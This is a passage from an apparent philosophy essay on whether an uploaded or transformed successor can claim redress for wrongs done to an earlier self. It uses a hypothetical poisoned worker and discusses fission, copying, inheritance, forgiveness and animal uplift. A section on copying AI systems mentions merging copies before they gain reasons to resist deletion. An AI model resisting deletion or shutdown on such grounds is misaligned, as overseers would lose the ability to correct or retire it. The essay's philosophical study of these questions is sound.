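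An on-off relation also creates a sharp cutoff. Under the earlier threshold, the employer would still owe the full $200,000 if three of Nora's steps were combined into one, but would owe the successor nothing if four were. This is more tolerable than a debt that gradually shrinks to nothing, because other rules can cover a claim lost at the cutoff. For example, the successor might still inherit the money.

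Steuwer's comparison of persons with paintings offers a reply to Parfit's thought that identity cannot matter if the facts that make it up do not. The *Mona Lisa* consists of a poplar panel and some pigments held together by oil, and described like that it sounds worthless. Its value comes from how the pigments are arranged. A life is similar, since a project or an ambition takes years to carry out. A grievance also extends over time. "The employer poisoned me and never paid" describes two things that happened at different times to somebody who lasted through both.

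### One relation or several?

The views discussed so far disagree about which single relation carries a claim. David Shoemaker, in *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns* (2007), questions whether there has to be a single one. Philosophers have usually expected one account of identity to explain responsibility, compensation and our concern for our own futures. Shoemaker argues that each may be related to identity in its own way.

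The case of a woman with total amnesia shows why this view is attractive. Suppose a machine crushed her leg the week before she lost her memory, and she had insulted a colleague that same morning. It is natural to blame her less for the insult, since she cannot remember it and may no longer have the temper that produced it. But her leg still hurts, and nobody would tell her that the injured woman is gone. Her responsibility for the insult seems to depend on her character, while her claim to compensation depends on the injury she still has.

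In Nora's case the different relations separate more than they ever have in a human life. The successor has no leg, and no lungs or nerves that the poison reached. It has little of the character Nora had when she defrauded the client. But it may well have her bank account, her legal name and the password to her email. A pluralist can consider each of her claims separately, and can say that the successor owns her savings without saying that it should feel guilty about the fraud.

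The danger is that people will choose whichever relation suits them. The successor's lawyers will appeal to continuity when they ask for the $200,000 and to the successor's transformed character when the client wants $20,000 back. Pluralism permits this combination, but anyone defending it would have to explain why a claim to compensation follows one relation and not another.

Marya Schechtman tried to answer the practical questions together. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she distinguished whether someone is the same person from which actions and experiences are truly that person's own. She answered the second question with the narrative view, on which people make events their own by giving them a place in their life stories. They need not write an autobiography, but they should generally be able to explain their actions. Their stories also have to fit the facts, so a man who sincerely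 but falsely believes he led the army at Waterloo is not responsible for the casualties.

On the narrative view, whether the poisoning belongs to the successor's life depends largely on how the successor relates to its past. If it thinks of the poisoning as something that happened to it, and this shapes how it deals with employers or with pain, the poisoning may belong to its life even though few other memories are left. If it merely stores a record of the five years, the poisoning may not. This plausibly explains what a person identifies with, but it would be a poor test of what a person is owed. A victim who copes by refusing to think about an assault can still sue the attacker, and it would be cruel to require her to make the assault central to her life first.

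In *Staying Alive* (2014), Schechtman later moved to what she called the person-life view. On this view, a person lasts as long as a single person's life does, and such a life has biological, psychological and social sides, which usually go together but need not all be present. A baby has no story to tell yet, and someone with advanced dementia may have lost hers, but other people feed them, name them and keep a place for them in the family. If Nora's brother still rings the successor on Sundays and argues with it about their parents, that counts in favour of her life having continued.

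This view explains better than the narrative view why a patient with dementia keeps her claims. It would be a problem if an employer could weaken a claim just by refusing to treat the successor as Nora, but on this view identity depends on a whole way of life, not on how one interested party treats her. A bigger difficulty is that ten uploads could all carry on Nora's life at once, for example by each ringing her brother on the same Sunday.

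### Ten successors and one debt

Suppose the engineers finish the twentieth step and run the resulting file on ten machines. Each of the ten minds has the same links to Nora and asks the employer for $200,000.

| Rule | Employer pays | Each successor receives | Effect of making more copies before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten full claims | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | Every extra copy brings in another $200,000 |
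| Ten equal shares | $200,000 | $20,000 | No gain overall, but one successor can gain at the others' expense |
| One joint claim | $200,000 | Whatever the ten agree | No gain overall, but extra copies might sway the decision |
| No claim | Nothing | Nothing | The employer gains from a second copy |

If ten uploaded copies of a poisoned worker each held her full claim against her employer, anyone with an unpaid claim could profit by copying herself for as long as a copy cost less than the claim was worth. The ten can reasonably complain that each of them is as good a survivor as a single upload would have been, so each deserves what a single upload would get. But that complaint is about the copying, and the employer did not make the copies. It poisoned one worker for five years. If it had made nine of the copies itself to dilute the claim, the successors would have a new grievance against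 it.

Some claims, such as the claim to an apology, cannot usefully be divided and do not need to be. The employer can apologise to ten minds almost as easily as to one. Continuing harm is another exception. If all ten still suffered because of the poisoning, and the money was meant to treat that suffering, it would have to cover treatment for all ten.

If identity is required, only Nora can hold her claim, so if none of the ten is Nora, nobody holds it. The employer could then escape a $200,000 debt cheaply by bribing a technician to start a second copy. A copy started innocently, such as a backup that somebody switched on by mistake, would also cancel the debt. A defender of identity can avoid this by letting the claim pass to Nora's estate, but then the ten are equally good heirs and presumably get $20,000 each.

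Equal shares seem the best rule for money, but giving every mind an equal share would reward copying. If one of the ten copied itself nine more times, there would be nineteen claimants with about $10,500 each, and the ten minds in its branch would have about $105,000 in total. Dividing the money equally among branches would prevent this, as some inheritance rules do when a dead child's share goes to that child's own children. Each of the original ten would have $20,000 to divide among its own copies, so none could gain by making more.

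A joint claim suits decisions that the ten cannot split, such as whether to take the employer to court at all. It works badly for forgiveness. If any one of them could release the employer from the whole debt, the employer could escape it by finding the most forgiving of the ten or by paying one of them $30,000. If a majority decides, each extra copy adds a vote. With separate shares, each successor can forgive only its own $20,000.

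Debts need a different rule, because splitting them would let a debtor cheat her creditors. If Nora's $50,000 loan split into ten debts of $5,000, she could leave all her money to one copy, and her brother would recover only $5,000. He should be able to collect the whole $50,000 from any successor that can pay, and that successor could then ask the others for their shares. As long as all ten are solvent, each receives $20,000 from the employer, owes $7,000 for the loan and the fraud, and keeps $13,000.

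### How many people did the employer poison?

Lewis's view of fission may bring back the ten full claims. He holds that the people who exist after a split were all there before it, sharing one body. If so, ten people shared Nora's body while she was ill. The employer poisoned all of them, so it seems to owe $2,000,000.

In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan show that Lewis's view can have bad results when combined with the idea that we should produce as much wellbeing as possible for as many people as possible. Six friends are dividing a pie. A sixth of the pie gives one person 32 units of enjoyment, and each further sixth gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. The friends should obviously share it equally. But one of them has an appointment next week to split into a hundred people, and on Lewis's view all hundred are already present. If that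 friend gets the whole pie, the other five lose 160 units in total, while the hundred gain 31 each, or 3,100. So the friend with the appointment should eat everything, even though the pie will be forgotten by the time of the split.

They also describe a dying patient whose doctor has a fission machine that causes chronic pain. If each of the two resulting people would have a life slightly more than half as good as the original one, the doctor has a duty to put the patient through the machine, because the two lives together would contain more good than the original. She should then put both of them through it again, even though everyone involved would be worse off than if she had never used the machine.

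Lewis softened this by counting people who share all their parts at a particular moment as one person at that moment, which gives one victim at the time of the poisoning. Briggs and Nolan think this does not help someone who wants to make the world better over all time and not just at one moment. They prefer to measure the wellbeing of person-stages, the temporary slices that make up a life, rather than that of whole overlapping people, so that a slice belonging to a hundred people counts only once.

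This is also the sensible way to count Nora's pain. She suffered for five years, and running her successor on ten machines does not turn them into fifty. If it did, how much the employer owed on the day she fell ill would have depended on what engineers did decades later.

Gradual change can also create overlapping people. Lewis imagined a Methuselah who lives for 969 years and changes so much that after 137 years nothing of his earlier psychology is left. If a person is the longest stretch of life in which every part is directly linked to every other, Methuselah is a vast number of people, each 137 years long. Nora can be divided in the same way. If any two stages of a person must share at least half their links, then by the earlier arithmetic a person can span three steps but not four, and eighteen overlapping people would exist between the upload and the twentieth step. Only one of them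 includes the woman who was poisoned, and that person ends after step three. Anyone who thinks claims follow direct connectedness has to explain why the employer should not simply wait until step four, when, on that view, her claim would have lapsed.

### Copying and merging artificial minds

Nobody can copy a human mind yet, but developers can easily copy an AI system, and two papers from 2026 discuss what is at stake for the copies. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, say that a system has a functional self when four things together guide its behaviour: it treats some states as its own, remembers a past, has a picture of its own traits, and has continuing goals. Two systems have the same functional self to the extent that these contents are alike and play the same role. Identical copies are separate candidates for moral concern, but they share the same interests,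 so a thousand copies do not have a thousand times as much at stake. As the copies have different experiences, their interests diverge, and deleting one becomes a greater potential harm.

If the ten successors are still identical and all want the employer to pay, they seem to share one interest, which a single payment can satisfy. Yoshizawa and Kanai acknowledge that this depends on welfare consisting of goals and commitments. If welfare consists of experience instead, we may have to count ten minds in pain separately.

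Their account is also unsuitable for deciding who is owed a debt, because whether a system has a given functional self depends only on its present contents, not on how it got them. If a third party wrote Nora's memories into a system with no connection to her, and the memories played the right role, that system would have the same functional self as an upload of her. That may be fine for deciding what would be good or bad for the system now, but a claim to compensation depends on what happened in the past. If a system sincerely remembers a poisoning that someone invented, there is no poisoner to compensate it. And a forger should not be able to create new claims against Nora's employer by writing her memories into other systems.

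Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, offers a formula for how much an agent has reason to care about others, including its own copies. The agent adds up everyone's wellbeing, after multiplying each being's wellbeing by its connectedness to the agent:

S = Σ c × w

In this formula, w is a being's wellbeing and c is its connectedness, the share of the agent's pattern that it carries, from 0 to 1. The pattern includes memories, traits and relationships. In the simplest version, beings that carry the same piece of the pattern split the credit for it equally. Ten identical copies therefore get a connectedness of 0.1 each, and if they are equally happy, together they count the same as one copy would. Hendrycks compares them to the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, where shredding 999 loses very little but shredding the last one loses the play.

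If we divided Nora's money by these shares, a successor could get more by erasing its siblings' memories of her, which is a worse incentive than the one we were trying to remove. Suppose her pattern at the time of copying has a hundred equal pieces. All ten successors keep eighty of them, and only one keeps the other twenty. That one would get 8 percent of the money for the shared pieces and 20 percent for the rest, or $56,000 in all. The other nine would get 8 percent each, or $16,000. The payments add up to $200,000 however many copies there are, so duplication alone never increases the total.

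A more basic problem is that, on Hendrycks's view, family and friends also carry part of a person's pattern, because they hold years of shared history. This makes sense as an account of whom Nora should care about, but not of who can sue her employer, since her brother would own part of her claim just for remembering their childhood. Steuwer offers a helpful distinction between remembering hearing someone give a lecture and seeming to remember giving it yourself. Her brother remembers Nora's illness as a hospital visitor, whereas an upload would remember it as the patient.

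Hendrycks also recommends merging temporary copies back together early, before they become distinct individuals with their own reasons to resist deletion. Merging is a useful test for the rules about money. Suppose an employer owes Nora's successor $200,000, and the successor divides into ten copies. If every copy had a full claim, they could collect $2,000,000 and then merge. If copying cancelled the claim, the employer would owe nothing after the split, and merging would presumably bring the debt back. If the copies held equal shares, their ten claims of $20,000 would merge into one claim of $200,000, and nobody would gain or lose anything.

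Merging with somebody else is a harder case. If the successor merged with an upload of Nora's brother, the same mind would owe the $50,000 and be entitled to it, so the loan would disappear, which seems harmless. If it merged with an upload of the manager who had poisoned her, the resulting mind would remember the five years as both Nora and the manager, and it is not obvious that it could excuse itself for the poisoning.

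## Can the later mind claim redress for wrongs done to the earlier self?

Redress is what a wrongdoer owes a victim afterwards, such as compensation or an apology. Even if the successor can hold some of Nora's claims, the employer may argue that the successor cannot claim redress for her five years of pain, because the pain ended before the successor existed. But some of the harm may continue even though the pain has ended.

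### Harm that continues and harm that is over

Suppose the engineers copied Nora's brain so faithfully that the successor still has flashbacks to the poisoning, and that removing them would cost $30,000. The employer's actions caused these flashbacks, and they are just as unpleasant whether or not the successor is Nora. So the successor has its own claim to the $30,000. In the same way, a builder who carelessly fits lead pipes may owe something to a tenant who moves in decades later.

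The $200,000 compensates for the five years themselves, which are over. To claim it, the successor needs some link to the woman who went through them.

A claim over continuing harm depends little on identity, as injuries before birth show. Under the British *Congenital Disabilities (Civil Liability) Act 1976*, a child born disabled through the fault of someone other than its mother can sue that person. The law treats the injury as if the child had suffered it immediately after birth, so a judge does not have to decide whether the fetus was already the same individual.

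The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether fetal alcohol syndrome shows that compensation may depend on a biological link to the earlier self. We might think that a child with the syndrome deserves compensation for what happened to her before birth, even though a fetus has hardly any psychology for her to be continuous with. But if she has the syndrome now, her claim doesn't need a link to the fetus. The example would support a biological link only if the harm had ended before she was born and we still thought that somebody owed her compensation.

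McMahan, in *It Might Have Been!*, measures what a being has at stake in its future by its time-relative interests. These are stronger when the future benefit is larger and when the being has closer mental links to the later self who would receive it. A fetus has almost no such links to the adult it may become, so it has very little at stake in that adult's life. McMahan uses this to explain why an abortion might do a fetus little harm, but it also seems to imply that injuring a fetus is nearly harmless. His initial answer is that an injured fetus usually grows into someone with interests of her own, which the injury then frustrates. The same answer works for the flashbacks. Nora may have had few links to the successor when she fell ill, but the successor now has its own interest in undisturbed rest, which the flashbacks frustrate.

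A clear case of finished harm is harder to find. Courts regularly award damages for pain that has stopped, and in England someone injured as a baby can usually sue until the age of 21, because the ordinary three-year limit starts at 18. But these claimants often have a lasting injury as well. Surgery on newborns provides a clearer case, because into the 1980s many surgeons operated on them with little or no anaesthetic. Suppose one of those babies is now a healthy woman of 45 who has no memory of the operation and no lasting effects from it. If the surgeon could easily have prevented the pain, many people would say that the hospital owes her at least an apology. If they are right, her claim does not depend on memory or character, because she shares almost none of either with the baby. But she still has the baby's body and brain. The successor has neither Nora's body nor her brain, so the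 woman's case gives little support to the successor's claim.

### Does the victim have to be the one who benefits?

The employer's lawyers could argue that compensating someone for a burden means giving that same person a benefit that makes up for it. Nora bore the burden, so unless the successor is Nora, paying it compensates nobody, even if it welcomes the money. Jeske (1993) understands compensation this way in *Persons, compensation, and utilitarianism*, and Parfit wrote that "Compensation presupposes personal identity."

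Parfit imagines deciding whether to let a child undergo some hardship that will bring a greater benefit, either to the child himself in adult life or to somebody else. Most people think it matters who benefits, because if it is the child, there is at least no unfairness. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, explains this by saying that compensation within a life is automatic. For example, the person who has a filling today is the one who avoids toothache next year.

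Yet Parfit (1986), in *Comments*, treated compensation between moments of one life as at least as problematic as compensation between people. This view would cast doubt even on ordinary damages for last year's car accident. Brink replies that the parts of a life are poor candidates for compensation. A momentary slice of a person does not last long enough to receive anything. Longer segments, such as Nora's thirties, overlap, so any one day belongs to indefinitely many of them, and we could not tell which to compensate. The obvious candidate is the whole person. This is a good reason to compensate people rather than segments, but it can't show that Nora and the successor are parts of the same person.

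Parfit also distinguishes compensating someone for a burden from outweighing it. A large enough benefit to a stranger might outweigh your pain without compensating you for it. A government could spend $200,000 on that basis, but the employer has harmed someone, and it can't meet its obligation to that person by giving the money to a more deserving cause.

Shoemaker (2016), in *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism*, denies that compensation requires identity. He argues that the burden need only have been the recipient's own, and that a burden can be someone's own in several ways. Suppose you break Johann's wrist, and he then enters a fugue state so complete that none of his psychology continues. Shoemaker calls the resulting man Sebastian. If you then heal the wrist and make it stronger than before, that looks like compensation, even though Sebastian is psychologically unconnected to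 Johann. In another case, you cause a man called Prince to have traumatic flashbacks, surgeons move his cerebrum into a different body, and you then remove the flashbacks. That also looks like compensation, although the patient is now a different animal.

Both examples are convincing, but in each the harm remains at the time of redress. Sebastian has a broken wrist, and the man with Prince's cerebrum has flashbacks. Each can complain on his own behalf, just as the successor can complain about its own flashbacks.

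Some of Shoemaker's other examples are closer to cases of harm that is already over. If a woman divided into two people, he thinks either of them could receive compensation for what she went through before the split, even though neither is identical to her. In another example, a player who spent the season on the bench may deserve the same compensation for the team's sacrifices as everyone else. The player is a weak precedent for the successor, since he belonged to the team while the others were making those sacrifices. The woman is a better precedent, and her case suggests that strong psychological links could support a claim for past pain without identity. But the two people she becomes would remember the burden as vividly as she did, while the successor, on the figures used earlier, has only about 1.2 percent of Nora's direct links.

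Changes in a victim can also make a particular form of redress unsuitable. In another of Shoemaker's cases, a stabbing damages Johann's coordination and destroys his love of cats, around which he had built his adult life. He becomes Sebastian, a comedian who makes fun of cats and the people who love them. Repairing the brain damage would benefit him by restoring his coordination, but it would also restore a love of cats that would probably ruin his act. If the poison had taken away Nora's pleasure in gardening, giving it back might be just as useless to her successor. Money is a safer form of redress because the successor can spend it on anything.

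### Inheriting the claim

If the successor isn't Nora, it might still collect the $200,000 as her heir. Legal systems have disagreed about whether a claim for pain can pass to an estate. English law lets an estate recover damages for what the dead person suffered, while California for many years did not. There is a case for the Californian rule, since money can't comfort the dead. But the rule also meant that a wrongdoer paid less if the victim died before the trial, which gave an employer that had poisoned somebody a reason to delay.

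Inheritance does not usually depend on whose memories the heir has. Suppose uploading ended Nora's life and her claim was all she owned.

| | Successor keeps | Brother gets | Client gets | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The successor is Nora | $130,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | Nothing |
| The successor is Nora's sole heir | $130,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Her brother is her sole heir | Nothing | $180,000 | $20,000 | Nothing |
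| The claim ends with Nora | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $200,000 |

If Nora made a will years before anyone offered her an upload, she may well have left everything to her brother. He would then recover his loan as a creditor and keep the remaining $130,000 as her heir. The successor would get nothing, even if it remembered every day of her illness. If the claim instead ended with her, the employer would keep the money, and her brother and her client would lose their money because of a poisoning they had no part in.

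So inheritance is a good way to stop the employer from profiting. It also lets the successor collect without pretending to have suffered, because an heir collects on the grounds that the employer wronged Nora. But it makes the successor's position depend on paperwork.

The successor can also claim some of the money without being Nora or her heir. If the employer had paid on time, Nora would have repaid her $70,000 of debts, and the bank account the successor now controls would hold $130,000 more. The employer's refusal to pay has therefore made the successor poorer. Bernard Boxill (2003) and George Sher, in *Transgenerational Compensation* (2005), made similar arguments about the descendants of slaves in the American South. The failure to compensate earlier generations may have wronged each later one by leaving it worse off.

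This argument gives a different sum from the original debt. If Nora would have spent $60,000 of the money on a last holiday, the successor has lost only $70,000. The argument also requires that the successor would have existed even if the employer had paid, which is doubtful if Nora chose uploading out of desperation. It is stronger for the time since the upload, because the successor already exists and the employer is still refusing to pay.

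### Does good fortune cancel the debt?

The employer may argue that the successor is now so rich that there is nothing left to compensate. In *Bradburn v Great Western Railway* (1874), an English court refused to reduce an injured passenger's damages because he had also collected on an accident insurance policy. He had paid for the policy, and the railway had no reason to benefit from his prudence. Likewise, Nora or her successor paid the engineers, so the employer should not owe less because of what the engineers achieved.

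Later good fortune cancels a claim only if it removes the loss itself. A successor with no nerves doesn't need treatment for nerve damage, so the employer doesn't have to pay for it. The employer still owes compensation for the five years of pain, which later success doesn't undo.

Sometimes the wrong itself makes the victim better off. McMahan takes an example from Feinberg in which a bad driver crashes and injures a passenger, but accidentally saves her life because she misses a plane that goes on to crash. James Woodward gave a similar example in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986). An airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved his life, but he still has a complaint against the airline.

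A person can therefore end up better off without having been compensated. If a thief steals $200 from you and later happens to buy your old car for $500 more than it is worth, you are $300 better off, but he still owes you $200. For a benefit to count as redress, the wrongdoer normally has to provide it in order to put the wrong right. The employer would have redressed the wrong to Nora if it had bought her upload to free her from a poisoned body and she had accepted it in settlement, but it would still owe her redress if it had bought the upload to test a product on her.

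McMahan's paper has a subtler argument for the employer. He describes a young philosopher who fails to get a job at the better of two departments. At first she is right to regret it. But at the other department she falls in love with a colleague and they have a child. After some years it is rational for her to be glad she didn't get the job, even if her life would have been better overall, because too much of what she now cares about would be missing from the other life. McMahan calls this the Divergent Lives Problem, and thinks it is especially acute for injuries before birth. A girl whose injury leaves her too clumsy to be a pianist may never want to be one. She becomes a philosophy professor instead, and there may be no time in her life when it would be rational, for her own sake, to wish the injury had not happened.

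The successor could easily be in this position. If Nora uploaded herself because she was ill, then without the poisoning there would have been no upload, and the successor would lack nearly everything it values. It could be glad the poisoning happened and still have a claim to compensation for it. Similarly, a drunk driver who breaks a man's leg still owes him compensation, even if the man met his wife in hospital and is very happy about how things turned out. The comparison with prenatal injury is also weak in an important respect, because McMahan's injured fetus had almost no interests when the injury occurred, whereas Nora was an adult who wanted the pain to stop on every day of those five years.

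The employer has a better argument if the successor is a new individual that the poisoning helped to create. An act can't make someone worse off than she would have been if she would not have existed without it. If the successor sues over its flashbacks, the employer can reply that the poisoning caused them but did not make the successor worse off, because the successor would not otherwise have existed. This is the nonidentity problem, and Rabenberg (2021), in *Prenatal Injury and the Nonidentity Problem*, argues that on some prominent views of identity and prudence, this problem or a very similar one can arise even after conception.

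An English court heard almost this defence in *Toombes v Mitchell* (2020). Evie Toombes, who was born with a spinal condition, said that a doctor had failed to advise her mother to take folic acid before conceiving. With the right advice, her mother would have waited and had a different child. According to the judgment, published by The National Archives, the doctor submitted that the injury Toombes alleged was her own existence. The law firm Carroll & O'Dea reports that the court found her claim lawful under the wording of the 1976 Act. It contrasts this with Australia, where the High Court had rejected a claim for "wrongful life" in *Harriton v Stephens*.

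The English result has some philosophical support. Elizabeth Harman argued in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004) that causing someone pain or disability harms her even if she would not otherwise have existed. On that view, a new successor can claim $30,000 for its flashbacks. It would still have no claim of its own to the $200,000, because it did not exist during the five years, and how it has fared since then doesn't change who suffered them.

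### Can later events overtake an old injustice?

Perhaps the employer once owed the money, but circumstances have changed so much that justice no longer requires it to pay. Jeremy Waldron made this kind of argument about stolen land in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992). He imagined several groups living on a savanna, each with its own waterhole. Group P unjustly forces its way into group Q's waterhole. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except Q's. Q would now have to share its water anyway, so P is entitled to drink there. In Waldron's terms, the change in circumstances has superseded the injustice of P's intrusion.

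Suppose the employer has only $200,000 left and forty of its other workers each need $5,000 for medicine. Waldron's reasoning suggests that the medicine should come first and the successor should not insist on its money. This reasoning is more plausible than Parfit's suggestion that a claim might weaken as its holder changes. The successor has to wait because it is rich and the workers are ill, and it would have to wait even if it remembered all of Nora's life.

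But the waterhole case gives the employer only limited support. P may drink because its members are thirsty, and they get no more than any other thirsty group. An employer that merely wants to keep its money has no comparable need. And if the rains returned and the other waterholes refilled, it would be natural to expect P to go home. Similarly, if the employer recovers financially after paying for the medicine, it should presumably pay the successor too, so the workers' need would only have suspended the debt.

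In *Historical Rights and Fair Shares* (1995), A. John Simmons replied to Waldron that people who have lost land unjustly can keep a claim to a share of that particular land, even if population growth or scarcity shrinks the share. By analogy, the successor might keep a claim to part of the $200,000. Supersession may also reward delay, since a wrongdoer who holds out long enough may find that circumstances have changed in its favour. This worry is serious in Nora's case because the money became unimportant to the successor through Nora's own efforts and the engineers' work. If that change released the employer, victims who rebuilt their lives would lose their claims by doing so.

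Waldron's essay also explains why the payment might matter to a mind that doesn't need it. In 1988 the United States agreed to pay $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American whom it had interned during the Second World War. The sum did not come close to replacing lost homes and businesses. Waldron thought such payments publicly acknowledged the injustice with something people take seriously. The successor might want the employer's $200,000 for the same reason, and might then give it away.

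### Who can forgive the employer?

Money can go to an heir or to a fund for poisoned workers, but an apology needs somebody to receive it. Suppose the head of the company phones the successor and apologizes.

If the successor is Nora, it can decide whether to forgive him even though it has forgotten the poisoning. In the same way, a patient whose doctor assaulted her under anaesthetic can decide whether to forgive him once she finds out.

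The case is less clear if the successor knows about the poisoning but no longer minds. Jeffrie Murphy, in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, described forgiveness as giving up resentment for moral reasons. On that account, someone without resentment has nothing to give up, so if the engineers deleted Nora's anger at step nine, she did not forgive the employer then. Brandon Warmke, in *The Normative Significance of Forgiveness* (2016), emphasises how forgiving changes what the two parties may expect of each other. The victim gives up the right to go on blaming, and the wrongdoer no longer owes further apologies. A mind without anger could do that, just as a bank can write off a loan without resenting the borrower.

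Both accounts need a condition about how the anger went away. If the employer had secretly paid for step nine, we should not treat the successor's calm as a reason to excuse the employer. Even if the change was innocent, a mind that can switch off pain should find out what pain is like before it forgives anyone.

A successor that isn't Nora has a different problem, because it may lack the standing to forgive what was done to her. In *The Sunflower*, Simon Wiesenthal describes how, when he was a concentration camp prisoner, a dying SS soldier asked his forgiveness for taking part in a massacre of Jews. Wiesenthal left without answering. Several later commentators thought he could not have forgiven the soldier even if he had wanted to, because only the dead victims had the standing to do so. A new successor would be in much the same position regarding Nora's five years. It could forgive the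 employer for the flashbacks the successor itself suffers, and Nora's brother could forgive what her illness did to him.

An intermediate possibility is that the earlier self's claim survives but the later self can't waive it. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, whatever he says later. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. We normally think that a person of sound mind can release you from a promise you made to him. But the wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that her husband is only a later self who can't speak for him.

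Suppose Nora told her brother in the fourth year of her illness that she would never forgive the employer. If the successor forgives the employer, her brother may feel as the Russian's wife did. But ordinary victims often swear that they will never forgive someone and later do, and we don't usually accuse them of betraying their younger selves. Nora's vow therefore adds very little to her brother's objection, which has to be that the successor is too different from her to speak for her. If he is right, the successor could not have forgiven the employer even if she had never made the vow.

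### An animal raised to a person's intelligence

An animal that suffers and later becomes a person combines most of these difficulties. Raising animals to roughly human intelligence is known as uplift, a term from David Brin's science fiction novels. George Dvorsky argued in *All Together Now* (2008) that if we develop the technology to enhance ourselves, we will have a duty to share it with other animals. Sarah Chan argued more conditionally in *Should We Enhance Animals?* (2009) that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, enhancing animals can be too. These arguments mainly concern what animals could gain, and a duty to benefit an animal could exist even if nobody had ever harmed it.

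In Brin's novels, uplift takes many generations, so an animal that suffered at the beginning would die long before its descendants could talk. Paying the descendants would be a form of inheritance. The question is harder when a single animal goes through the whole change. Suppose researchers burn a chimpanzee in an experiment. The burns heal, and years later engineers gradually raise her intelligence until she can read the laboratory's records of what happened to her.

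If her hand is still stiff, she has a claim for that, whoever she is. The pain is over. She has the chimpanzee's body and, unless the engineers replaced most of it, the chimpanzee's brain, so Olson and McMahan could both say that she is the individual whom the researchers burned, which neither would say of Nora's successor. Her psychological links may be weaker than the successor's, because a chimpanzee has no life story to pass on and few plans for the distant future. She is most like the woman who had surgery as a newborn. Anyone who thinks the hospital owes that woman an apology should probably think the laboratory owes her one too. (Whether her new abilities make the old burns a graver wrong is a separate matter.)

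The researchers might say that they have already compensated the chimpanzee by making her a person. On McMahan's account of interests, this is doubtful. Suppose the person's life would contain 100 units of good, but the chimpanzee's links to that person have a strength of only 0.05. Her time-relative interest in becoming that person is then 5. A comfortable retirement as a chimpanzee might contain only 10 units, but with links of 0.8, her interest in it would be 8. These invented figures show how a much better life can be worse compensation.

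The philosopher Trent Dougherty gives the most detailed argument that a later transformation could make up for animal suffering, in his book on why a good God would allow such suffering. He proposes that God will resurrect some animals and turn them into persons, like the talking animals of Narnia. In his account, as described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Problem of Animal Pain*, an emissary tells each animal the story of its life, including the suffering. If the animal accepts that life as part of something immensely valuable, it becomes a saint and enters heaven.

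Dougherty thinks that God does more than compensate the animals for their pain. He follows the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in distinguishing balancing off an evil from defeating it. A large enough reward could balance off the pain. The pain is defeated only if it becomes part of a whole that is incomparably better than it could have been without the pain, and the victims can see this for themselves.

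The theologian Marilyn McCord Adams objected that animals were not persons before they died and would lack the necessary memories, so they could not identify with these stories. Dougherty answered that she meant particular episodes of suffering, whereas he meant general kinds that could happen in a world like ours. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the story is secondhand and abstract either way. A deer that burned to death in a forest fire would decide whether to accept its life on the basis of a report.

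The objection that the one compensated is not the one who suffered is even more damaging to Dougherty's theory than to an ordinary payment. An heir can collect money for someone else's pain, but if the animal's acceptance is what defeats the evil, the sufferer itself has to accept. If the talking deer is a new individual, it cannot accept the fire on the old deer's behalf, just as Wiesenthal could not forgive the soldier on behalf of the dead.

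Dougherty compares animals to human infants. According to Evolutionary Theodicy's *The eschatological dimension of the problem*, he thinks that infants who die would also need far greater mental powers to make sense of their lives, and many Christians already expect God to provide for them. This is a fair reply to a believer who accepts the idea for infants and rejects it for deer, but it doesn't help with the doubt about identity, which applies to infants as well. The theologian John Schneider worries that Dougherty has strayed too far from continuity of identity, and questions whether animals need to understand their lives in this way at all.

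Researchers on Earth, at least, can avoid much of the problem by giving the chimpanzee anything they owe her for the burns before anyone enhances her. Good food, company and trees to climb would benefit the animal they hurt, whichever theory of identity is true.

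## Do the earlier self's interests and wishes still count after the change?

Redress concerns what somebody did to Nora. She also had an interest in what would happen to her, and wishes about what other people should do after the change, such as destroying her diaries unread. By the time anyone can act on those wishes, the mind that came from hers may no longer share them.

### What did Nora stand to gain?

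Before the upload, an adviser acting only for Nora's sake would have wanted to know how much good the change would do her. McMahan's measure in *The Ethics of Killing* is again the time-relative interest:

interest now = value of the future good × strength of the links

Full-strength links count as 1 and weaker ones as a fraction, so a good of 100 with links of 0.05 counted as only 5 for the chimpanzee. Multiplying the two numbers is a simplification. Nobody can measure the links on a scale from 0 to 1, and they are stronger to next week than to next decade, so each part of a future would need its own discount.

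McMahan supports the discount with a case he calls The Cure. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years, without pain or disability. A treatment would give you about sixty more years, but you would remember nothing of your past, and your character and values would be radically different. Those sixty years would by themselves be better than your whole life without the treatment. McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking it would be wise, and many to be deeply opposed. They could be right if the value of each future is multiplied by the strength of your links to it. If each year is worth 1 unit, your links to the next five years average 0.9, and your links to the treated person are 0.05, then refusing is worth 4.5 and accepting only 3. The treatment would be in your interest only if your links to the treated person were stronger than 0.075.

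McMahan applies the same reasoning to enhancement. If a change would make you as different from your present self as you are from a dog, with emotions you cannot now conceive of, he thinks you might have little or no self-interested reason to want it, even if you would survive it. On the earlier figures, the successor has about 1.2 percent of the original links, so its life would have to be more than eighty times as good as the one Nora was giving up. A mind that lived for ten thousand years might reach that through length alone. Simply multiplying the value of its life by the share of links that remain would then favor the change, but McMahan suspects that there is a limit to how far a better mind can make up for weaker links.

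The discount also seems to make ordinary self-improvement not worthwhile, since anyone who becomes wiser or kinder breaks some links with her earlier self. McMahan replies that people usually improve by trying to, and that an intention is linked to its fulfilment, perhaps more deeply than a belief is to the same belief ten years later. This reply helps Nora if she planned the kind of mind she wanted and each stage continued the plan, but not if the engineers installed whatever scored best on their tests. Even a good plan may not last, because by step fifteen there may be nobody who remembers making it.

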